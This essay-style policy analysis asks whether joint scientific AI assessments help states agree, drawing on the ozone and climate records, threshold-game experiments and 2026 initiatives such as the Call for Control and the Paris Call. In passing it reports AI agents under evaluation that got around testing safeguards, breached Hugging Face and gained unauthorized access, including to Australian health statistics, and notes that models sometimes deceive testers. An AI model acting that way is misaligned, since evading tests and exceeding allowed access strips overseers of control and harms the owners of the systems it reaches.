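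In Haas's account, the experts want a particular policy, and a published report is only one of their tools for promoting it. The experts who wrote Bengio's report share standards of evidence, but they disagree about what to expect from AI and recommend no policy, so as a group they hardly fit Haas's description. A smaller group among them might, since Bengio and Privitera came much closer to it when they helped draft the EU's code of practice.

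Haas accepted that power limits what experts can achieve. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who shaped the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most researchers had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Even if experts were active when governments agreed, a single case can't easily show that the governments would have failed to agree without them.

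### The ozone record

Ozone is the favourite example of science leading to agreement. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The main events came in this order:

| Date | Science | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Two chemists publish the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone | |
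| 1978 | | The United States bans non-essential CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention: states agree to cooperate, mainly on research |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole | |
| 1986 | The World Meteorological Organization publishes a three-volume international assessment | |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol: states agree to cut CFCs by about half |
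| October 1987 | A chemist tells the US Congress that industrial gases are largely to blame for the hole | |
| 1988 | NASA publishes a new assessment | |
| June 1990 | | States agree to phase out CFCs |

The Vienna Convention came before the ozone hole was reported and before the big assessment, so it cannot have been a response to either. Negotiators already had eleven years of scientists' warnings about CFCs and some smaller reviews, but the convention required no cuts in CFCs.

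The Montreal Protocol fits the argument better. Negotiators had the 1986 assessment, and in 1987 the UN's environment programme held a scientific meeting to compare different models' predictions under various strategies for controlling CFCs. Governments learned roughly what each option would achieve. The AI assessments contain no close equivalent, partly because governments have not proposed a comparable set of options. Bengio's team and the UN Panel could presumably supply such a comparison without breaking their rule against recommending policies.

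Even so, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. A month later, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress there was "no longer reason to doubt" the role of industrial gases (quoted in Haas 1992, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*). By 1990 the evidence was stronger, and states strengthened the agreement to a phase-out. The ozone record therefore supports the claim that assessments help states tighten an agreement at least as well as it supports the claim that assessments produce one.

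Haas based that article on documents and more than 35 interviews, and concluded that atmospheric scientists and their allies affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. He thought their most important influence was on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. Once those two changed their positions, other governments and companies faced a different situation. The experts therefore needed to persuade the two most important actors rather than every state at once. The equivalents in AI would be the United States and a few American companies, and the United States is the government that declined to endorse the 2026 report.

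### The climate record

Climate change had a larger assessment body than ozone, but states reached a weaker agreement on it. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and adopted the UN climate convention only two years later, in May 1992. As with ozone, they acted before scientists had proof. In 1990 the scientists were certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases, but they did not expect to detect the resulting warming unequivocally for a decade or more.

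In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but they did not define "dangerous", and no country took on a binding cut. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Governments settled on a limit of 2°C of warming in 2009, considered 1.5°C a year later, and put both figures into the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country choose its own target. The IPCC became more confident in its findings with every report over those 25 years. If doubt about the science had been the main obstacle, the agreements should have become stricter at roughly the same pace.

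Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) are more positive about the IPCC in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*. They credit its assessments with forming the scientific basis of the Paris Agreement and later talks, and think that line-by-line approval secured governments' support. The assessments probably spared negotiators many arguments about basic facts, but negotiators who agree on the facts can still delay cutting emissions.

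Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments created the IPCC when they were already worried enough about the climate to want advice. The same worry could have led to both the 1990 report and the 1992 convention, making the report look more influential than it was. The governments that commissioned Bengio's report at Bletchley had likewise just declared that frontier AI was dangerous.

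Researchers who compared many environmental assessments found the same unevenness. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, write that their team first expected the content of reports to explain most of the differences in influence. After the first round of case studies, they decided that the report was almost always the wrong thing to study, because influence depended on the longer process in which scientists, officials and others argued, learned and came to trust one another, or failed to.

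They also came to treat credibility, legitimacy and salience as judgements each audience makes for itself, rather than as properties of an assessment. An assessment can therefore succeed in one country and fail in another. For example, global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. In Central and Eastern Europe, assessments of acid rain gained influence largely because politics had changed, while the assessments had changed little. In climate science, a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, transformed the debate after earlier assessments had failed to, partly because of the political context as well as the content.

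According to Clark and colleagues, officials ignore new information when they have already committed to a goal, think the issue doesn't deserve their attention, or believe that other states respond only to power. Meeting all three of an audience's tests seemed necessary for influence but not sufficient. Clark and colleagues chose their cases for variety, so they offer these findings as propositions for others to test. Still, a joint assessment appears to narrow disagreement mainly among governments that trust the process and were already inclined to listen.

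### Interests and costs

A rival school thinks that scientific agreement matters less than what each state stands to gain or lose. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, predict a state's position from how badly an environmental problem will hurt it and how much prevention will cost it. States that face heavy damage and low costs push for strict rules, while those that face little damage and high costs resist them. States for which both are high or both are low fall in between.

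On ozone, states largely behaved as the theory predicted. On acid rain, it correctly identified only the strongest supporters of rules. On climate, another researcher, Ian Rowlands, sorted 24 countries into three expected kinds of behaviour and found that 11 behaved as expected, which is modestly better than the roughly eight that random guessing would have got right.

For ozone, interests aligned unusually well. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (Legal Planet, 2019) points out that the countries that emitted most of the gases were also the likely victims, because industrialised countries lie at high latitudes, close to the growing holes. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), the problem also had a largely technological solution, which gave companies a central part in solving it. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) attributes the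 different outcomes of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols mostly to American judgements of costs and benefits. Sunstein notes that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, whereas cutting greenhouse gases alone would have achieved little. The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that this comparison plays down other differences between the two problems, and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method.

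The best evidence for the rival school is Sunstein's comparison of ozone and climate policy, which Orszag and Dinan (2008) use in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The United States supported controls on ozone-depleting gases early and strongly, while Britain was reluctant. On greenhouse gases they swapped sides. Scientists in the two countries read the same journals, and both governments had the same international assessments each time, so shared science seems unable to explain why they split twice, in opposite directions.

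But governments often learn from scientists what their interests are. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after discovering how badly its own forests were damaged. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta acknowledge that a country's perceived vulnerability can change even when the environment has not, and suggest that China would favour larger emission cuts if it judged the threat to its coasts to be greater. A finding about a country's own losses, or about a cheaper remedy, may therefore do more to encourage agreement than a general warning of danger to the world.

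### When everyone shares the same uncertainty

Suppose ten states can prevent a disaster only if their combined restraint reaches some threshold. Each state loses 1 for every unit of restraint it provides. If the total falls short of the threshold, each state also loses 5.

If ten states each plan to give one unit and all know that the threshold is 10, none has a reason to cheat. When the other nine give their units, the last unit costs its giver 1 and saves it 5, so any sensible government will provide it. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement.

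Now suppose the experts know only that the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. One more unit raises the chance of reaching it by one in twenty. On average, that saves the giver 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, which is less than the 1 it costs, so a self-interested state gives nothing. The same unit saves the ten states 2.5 in total, so they would do best to give 20 units between them, at a cost of 2 each, but they give none and lose 5 each.

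These states have all read and fully accept the same assessment, yet they still fail to reach an agreement. The obstacle here is uncertainty that they all share, whereas the argument from shared science is based on the premise that disagreement is the obstacle.

Better science can help, but only if it greatly reduces uncertainty about the threshold. If experts narrowed the range from twenty possible values to ten, a unit would save its giver 0.5, which is still too little to make it worth giving. Fewer than five values would have to remain. A larger loss would also make giving worthwhile. If each state stood to lose 25 rather than 5, a unit would save its giver 1.25 even with all twenty values possible. An assessment that convinced governments that the disaster would be far worse than they thought could change their behaviour without locating the threshold.

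A known threshold doesn't guarantee success either. If the other nine states give nothing, one state's single unit achieves nothing, and a state that provided all ten units by itself would give up 10 to avoid losing 5. Giving nothing is therefore stable too, and states have to trust one another to move from there to the better outcome.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested a more elaborate version on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy chips, which stood for emission cuts. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges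 of how much they would contribute.

The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, and only the range varied. A group could reach 150 if each member spent €6 on fifteen chips. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents it earns back, so by the same reasoning as above, players should keep cooperating as long as the range is no wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

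| Possible thresholds | Groups out of ten that avoided catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0, though one group lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

Widening the range slightly, from 145–155 to 140–160, was enough to end successful cooperation. Players also broke more promises as the range widened. By contrast, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no difference.

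Climate scientists hope to detect early warnings of a tipping point. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested how people respond to such warnings in a ten-round game with 750 people in groups of five. Halfway through, some groups learned that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed, but also that the average threshold had risen from 100 tokens to 150. They contributed more than groups that never received a warning, but not significantly more than groups that had been aiming at the uncertain higher threshold from the start. The researchers concluded that such a warning may come too late to prevent a crossing. In their previous experiment, where the threshold stayed in place, a warning that removed 70% of the uncertainty had no effect, but removing 90% of it more than doubled the chance of success.

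Uncertainty about a threshold does not always reduce cooperation. In the same study by Hurlstone and colleagues, it did not significantly reduce contributions when the average threshold was 100, but it did when the goal was more demanding. They also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

The participants were students playing for a few euros, whereas governments differ in size, face voters and can threaten one another with tariffs. But the students all had exactly the same information and no reason to doubt it, an advantage no government has, so the experiments tested the effect of shared knowledge under the most favorable conditions.

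### What this means for AI

Experts disagree about AI more than they do about the climate. At the February session, Bengio said that AI scientists don't always agree on what to expect, or even on how to interpret the existing science. This weakens the premise that a joint assessment narrows disagreement. A minister who reads that some experts expect a loss of control soon and others think it is decades away can pick the view that suits the government's policy.

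A report can still narrow the range of respectable opinion, for example by documenting that models do sometimes deceive their testers. Bengio also argued that policymakers should pay attention to mere clues when the possible outcome is catastrophic, and he compared AI to climate tipping points. In the worked example, this means relying on the size of the loss when nobody can locate the threshold. This is a sound reply, and governments did act on ozone and climate before the science was settled. But the loss has to be large and likely enough to outweigh what each state gives up by restraining itself, and its likelihood is one of the things the experts dispute.

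The same premise is weaker for AI because companies hold much of the evidence. James Lovelock, an independent scientist, found CFCs in the atmosphere with equipment he had designed, and any government that doubted the result could take its own measurements. Nobody can test an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission. Since most of the leading developers are American, a Chinese official might also suspect that the evidence they release serves American interests. Clark and colleagues note that scholars of international relations expect this kind of suspicion between governments.

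Some evidence is available despite the secrecy. Anyone can test released models, and some failures become public, as the Hugging Face breach did. California's law now requires developers to report critical incidents. These sources could give the next assessments firmer evidence, although they mostly reveal a danger after it has appeared.

Because AI capabilities change between editions, any agreement among experts also goes out of date quickly. Even if an assessment narrows the disagreement in February, governments may be negotiating over different systems by the autumn. The threshold can move too, as it did for the groups that received a warning halfway through. Since a treaty usually takes years, these changes make shared understanding less likely to lead to agreement.

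Negotiators can partly solve this by planning for revision. After the Montreal Protocol, governments sped up the phase-out of one group of substitute gases in 2007 and added another group in 2016, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a research programme at Duke University. Those revisions to the ozone rules came years apart, which would be slow for AI. Bengio favoured high-level principles for AI because "the details are going to change", but governments have already agreed on many principles at the summits without accepting any duties.

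Rivalry between the leading states is the strongest reason to doubt that shared science makes agreement more likely, because it can prevent cooperation even when states agree about the danger. American and Chinese leaders could accept every finding in Bengio's report and still reject restraint, each fearing that the other would pull ahead. That fear makes restraint riskier for them than contributing was for players in the threshold games, who gave up money but did not become weaker than an enemy. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme, both countries would probably count as states with much to lose from a disaster and much to give up by preventing one, so they would be neither leaders nor outright opponents.

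Rivals have cooperated on a technical danger before. Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that a community of American experts played a key role in creating an international understanding of nuclear arms control. These experts were several factions that shared some common ground, so disagreement among AI researchers need not prevent a similar result. But the United States and China cannot yet check each other's AI training as easily as the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space.

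AI resembles ozone more than climate in one respect. The countries that build the most capable systems would be among the first victims if they lost control of one, just as the main producers of CFCs were among the likely victims of ozone loss. An assessment with convincing evidence of this might change how Washington or Beijing sees its own interests, even if that government did not trust the other at all. The incident channel the two governments agreed to in September 2026 suggests that they already see some common danger, though neither has said that a scientific report persuaded it.

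The threshold experiments suggest that if the evidence stays as uncertain as it is now, fear of the disaster will not be enough to sustain an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that states in this position need to enforce cooperation themselves, and they cite the Montreal Protocol, whose parties did so by restricting trade.

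## Agreements that leave out leading AI states

The Montreal Protocol benefited from having the United States, home of the largest producer of CFCs, as a party. Governments that want an agreement on frontier AI lack this advantage. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and neither it nor China signed the two main safety texts of autumn 2026.

A scientific report can be produced without the support of either government. American researchers and companies worked on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report even though the US government declined to endorse it. An agreement based on the report's findings is harder to run without these governments, because a state that hosts leading developers controls access to their models, has the most power to bind those developers, and influences other governments.

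### What the host state controls

Developers decide who may test an unreleased model, but their government can overrule them. In summer 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, according to Fortune (2026). The same controls could presumably cut off a foreign testing institute's access to models.

Without issuing a formal order, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that the administration had reversed this decision, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, and it is unclear whether the companies had complied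 with the request. If they had, a joint report would also have had less independent evidence to draw on, because the institute is one of the few bodies outside the United States that tests American models before release.

The power to bind companies is less one-sided. The EU can set conditions for models that companies offer in Europe, and California has its own law on frontier developers. But a condition of sale is hard to apply to a model that a company is still testing or uses only internally. The agents that breached Hugging Face were under evaluation at OpenAI, where the American authorities had by far the most direct power to step in. The American authorities have begun to use some of that power. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

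Political weight is harder to measure, but the United States has tried to use its own. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that the United States would press members of the G20, a forum of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies. Three weeks later, a group of mostly smaller states proposed one.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

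President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They wanted to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stubb's office published the text on 21 September 2026, and the Dutch government released it a day later, on the eve of the Security Council's debate on AI safety.

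The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
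3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

The first request, for "mandatory" testing, is oddly worded because it is addressed to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. Only a legislature or regulator can do that, and for most frontier models the obvious one is American or Chinese. The third request is the most ambitious, though states are asked only to "explore" the idea.

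At launch the Call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The Call was open to further leaders, so another country may have joined overnight. Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

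Ten of the 20 countries are also among the 29 listed in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. About a third of the report's backers signed at launch, compared with roughly one in sixteen other UN members. Taking part in the report may have made governments more willing to sign, but governments already worried about AI would have been more likely to do both. Neither Norway nor Finland, which started the Call, has its own nominee on the report's Expert Advisory Panel, although Finland shares the EU's. Britain, which hosts the report, did not sign.

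The Call names neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel. Its leaders justify it by citing recent events in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". That describes the Hugging Face breach, which newspapers had reported. They also mention warnings from unnamed "leading scientists and executives".

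A scientific assessment would fit best in the third request, because someone has to judge when a model has crossed a threshold, and the signatories did not say who. The UN Panel could judge released models, and unreleased ones to the extent that their developers cooperated.

When the Security Council met on 23 September, Kratsios warned against a drift toward global governance. The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council cannot create the proposed institution if either objects. The General Assembly could create it over an American objection, just as it appointed the UN Panel, but it could not give the institution's inspectors access to American laboratories.

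### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, some of the same governments tried to involve the companies directly. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and many of them signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So three of the large states missing from the September Call joined this one.

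Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed too, although the US government did not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China did not sign.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use", a stage of development that foreign market rules mostly don't cover. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker because it applies "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access today could keep that promise without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

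The signatories list five earlier efforts that laid the groundwork for the agreement, including the September Call and the Security Council meeting. Neither scientific report is among them, though Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, signed as a civil society supporter. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold results of stress tests and attempts to make models misbehave. Comparable results are scarce, so the writers of the next scientific reports could use these if the signatories deliver them.

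The copies of the declaration also differ by one word. The French and Dutch governments' versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not. Verification is the part signatories would find hardest to do without the host state.

### The American and Chinese groupings

The United States and China each lead their own grouping. At the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a pro-growth approach. IANS reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who presented the statement, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

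Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative behind the summit, has 24 signatories and some funding. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million. It wanted a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. Although the platform is not intended for treaty verification, a reliable record of where AI chips go would also help anyone who later had to verify a treaty.

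China's grouping is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's state planning commission published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, one of which is security governance.

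Tanner and colleagues do not describe either grouping as having a scientific body or using either joint report. A statement about AI's opportunities can be written without much assessment of its risks. The Chinese side has shown more interest in testing. In Geneva that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity to evaluate models. This initiative is separate from the new organisation, but if the two are combined, China's partners and the signatories of the Paris Call could end up relying on different sets of tests. The joint reports would then be among the few places where experts from both sides compared the results.

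States can join more than one grouping. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Call for Control in September.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants the absent states to join the same agreement as everyone else. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He said Britain would work towards a common set of global principles and standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, along with 17 other countries, the EU and the African Union.

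Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. This may be why he stayed out of the Call that week, since a broker has some reason to avoid a text that two of the main parties have not signed. But Britain signed the Paris Call in November, when the same two parties were missing.

The plan became more specific on 30 November. Burnham warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These measures overlap heavily with the Call's first two requests. The reported elements do not include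 the Call's request for a new international institution, which is the one the United States would find hardest to accept.

The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block or weaken the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article relaying a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If that phrase reflects British thinking, the government may already expect to go ahead without some members.

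Waiting for the G20 can also delay domestic regulation. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain is itself a host state and could bind at least one leading developer to some extent by law. If the talks drag on, governments that oppose any rules will in effect have delayed Britain's legislation.

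Britain has meanwhile been making smaller arrangements. On 12 November it signed the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under which the two countries' AI institutes will share testing and evaluation practices. The ministers also want to make international governance more compatible, and state that the text creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

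No public account of the Manchester Compact seems to mention a role for the International AI Safety Report, although Britain pays for the report's secretariat. The report would be an obvious source of shared definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been discussing AI risks with each other while staying out of the texts that other governments signed. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing. Negotiators raised the subject that weekend during trade talks. Bessent called the meeting very successful (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026), and the Chinese account was also positive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

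The main proposal was a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". That same week, Trump told the UN to leave AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Gold). These positions are consistent if the administration objects to being supervised but is willing to exchange warnings with a rival. After Trump and Xi Jinping met, their governments announced the alert system and a further dialogue in November.

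It is unclear how much has happened since. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would follow one. No outcome published by early December seems to have settled any of this.

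The two governments do not appear to have cited either scientific report in these talks. They would still need to agree on what counts as an incident, and for that they could draw on the reports, which neither side wrote alone. But a military or intelligence agency may prefer its own definition, especially if the public one would require it to reveal more.

### Whether to start without them

The case for starting with willing states depends on what they want to do together. Some kinds of cooperation help even if only a few states take part. When Australia found that an OpenAI agent had accessed its health statistics, it could tell the other signatories of the Call so they could check their own databases. Each additional country that shares such reports makes the system more useful.

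Agreements to restrain AI development are different because they depend on the leading states. The UN Panel estimates that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers. If every other country agreed to slow down, the agreement would affect at most a tenth of that capacity. In a threshold game like the one Barrett and Dannenberg tested, players who held back would make the sacrifice and still suffer the catastrophe if too few others joined them.

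The Call mixes the two kinds of cooperation, so its signatories can fulfil parts of each request alone:

| The Call asks for | What signatories can do alone | What they need from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Test models offered in their own markets | Access to models that companies use only internally |
| Incident sharing | Report what happens on their territory | An account of what went wrong inside the developer |
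| An institution that verifies | Found it and train its staff | Entry for its inspectors |

Supporters of starting with a small group can point to how quickly such groups grow. The Paris Call went from six states to nine within a day. Companies can also join before their governments do, as several American companies did in Paris, and a later administration can sign the finished text. American policy can evidently change. Within three weeks of the September Call, the US government had required developers to report incidents and had reportedly stopped discouraging them from working with British testers.

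Those changes are weak evidence that the Call worked, because the breach at Hugging Face, pressure from voters or the companies' own wishes could each explain them. Growth in numbers is also a poor measure of substance when the newcomers take on no duties. And a company can keep its promise only while its government allows it, so the American request about British testing matters even though Washington dropped it.

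The opposing view is that declarations are empty without the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. A November 2026 report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, takes roughly this position. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which relies on the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, the report found that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress and that the declarations had no legal force or effect as norms. The report held that rules to deal with the risks are possible only if the two countries cooperate, and criticised both for treating AI as a contest they have to win.

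Partial agreements might even make things worse. Governments that sign one may feel they have dealt with the problem. A firm facing strict rules in one country could move its riskiest work to another. American officials could also treat a new institution as proof of the drift they have been warning about, and become harder to persuade.

AI100 is probably right about restraint, because it would be hard to design a slowdown that worked without both the United States and China. People who want a slowdown tend to agree. Fortune reported that a July 2026 letter on slowing AI development asked for tools, built with international coordination, that could hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But the objection does not show that other states should wait before they train evaluators or warn one another about incidents, since those measures are useful even if Washington and Beijing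 never sign an agreement.

An agreement between only the United States and China would also leave many problems unsolved, because each has reasons to hide an embarrassing failure from the other. Third countries can sometimes notice what the two powers would rather not report, as Australia did.

If willing states go first, they would be wise to take their definitions and thresholds from the joint reports rather than write their own. The UN Panel has members from both countries, so if either government later wanted to join, it would not have to adopt categories that only foreigners had chosen.
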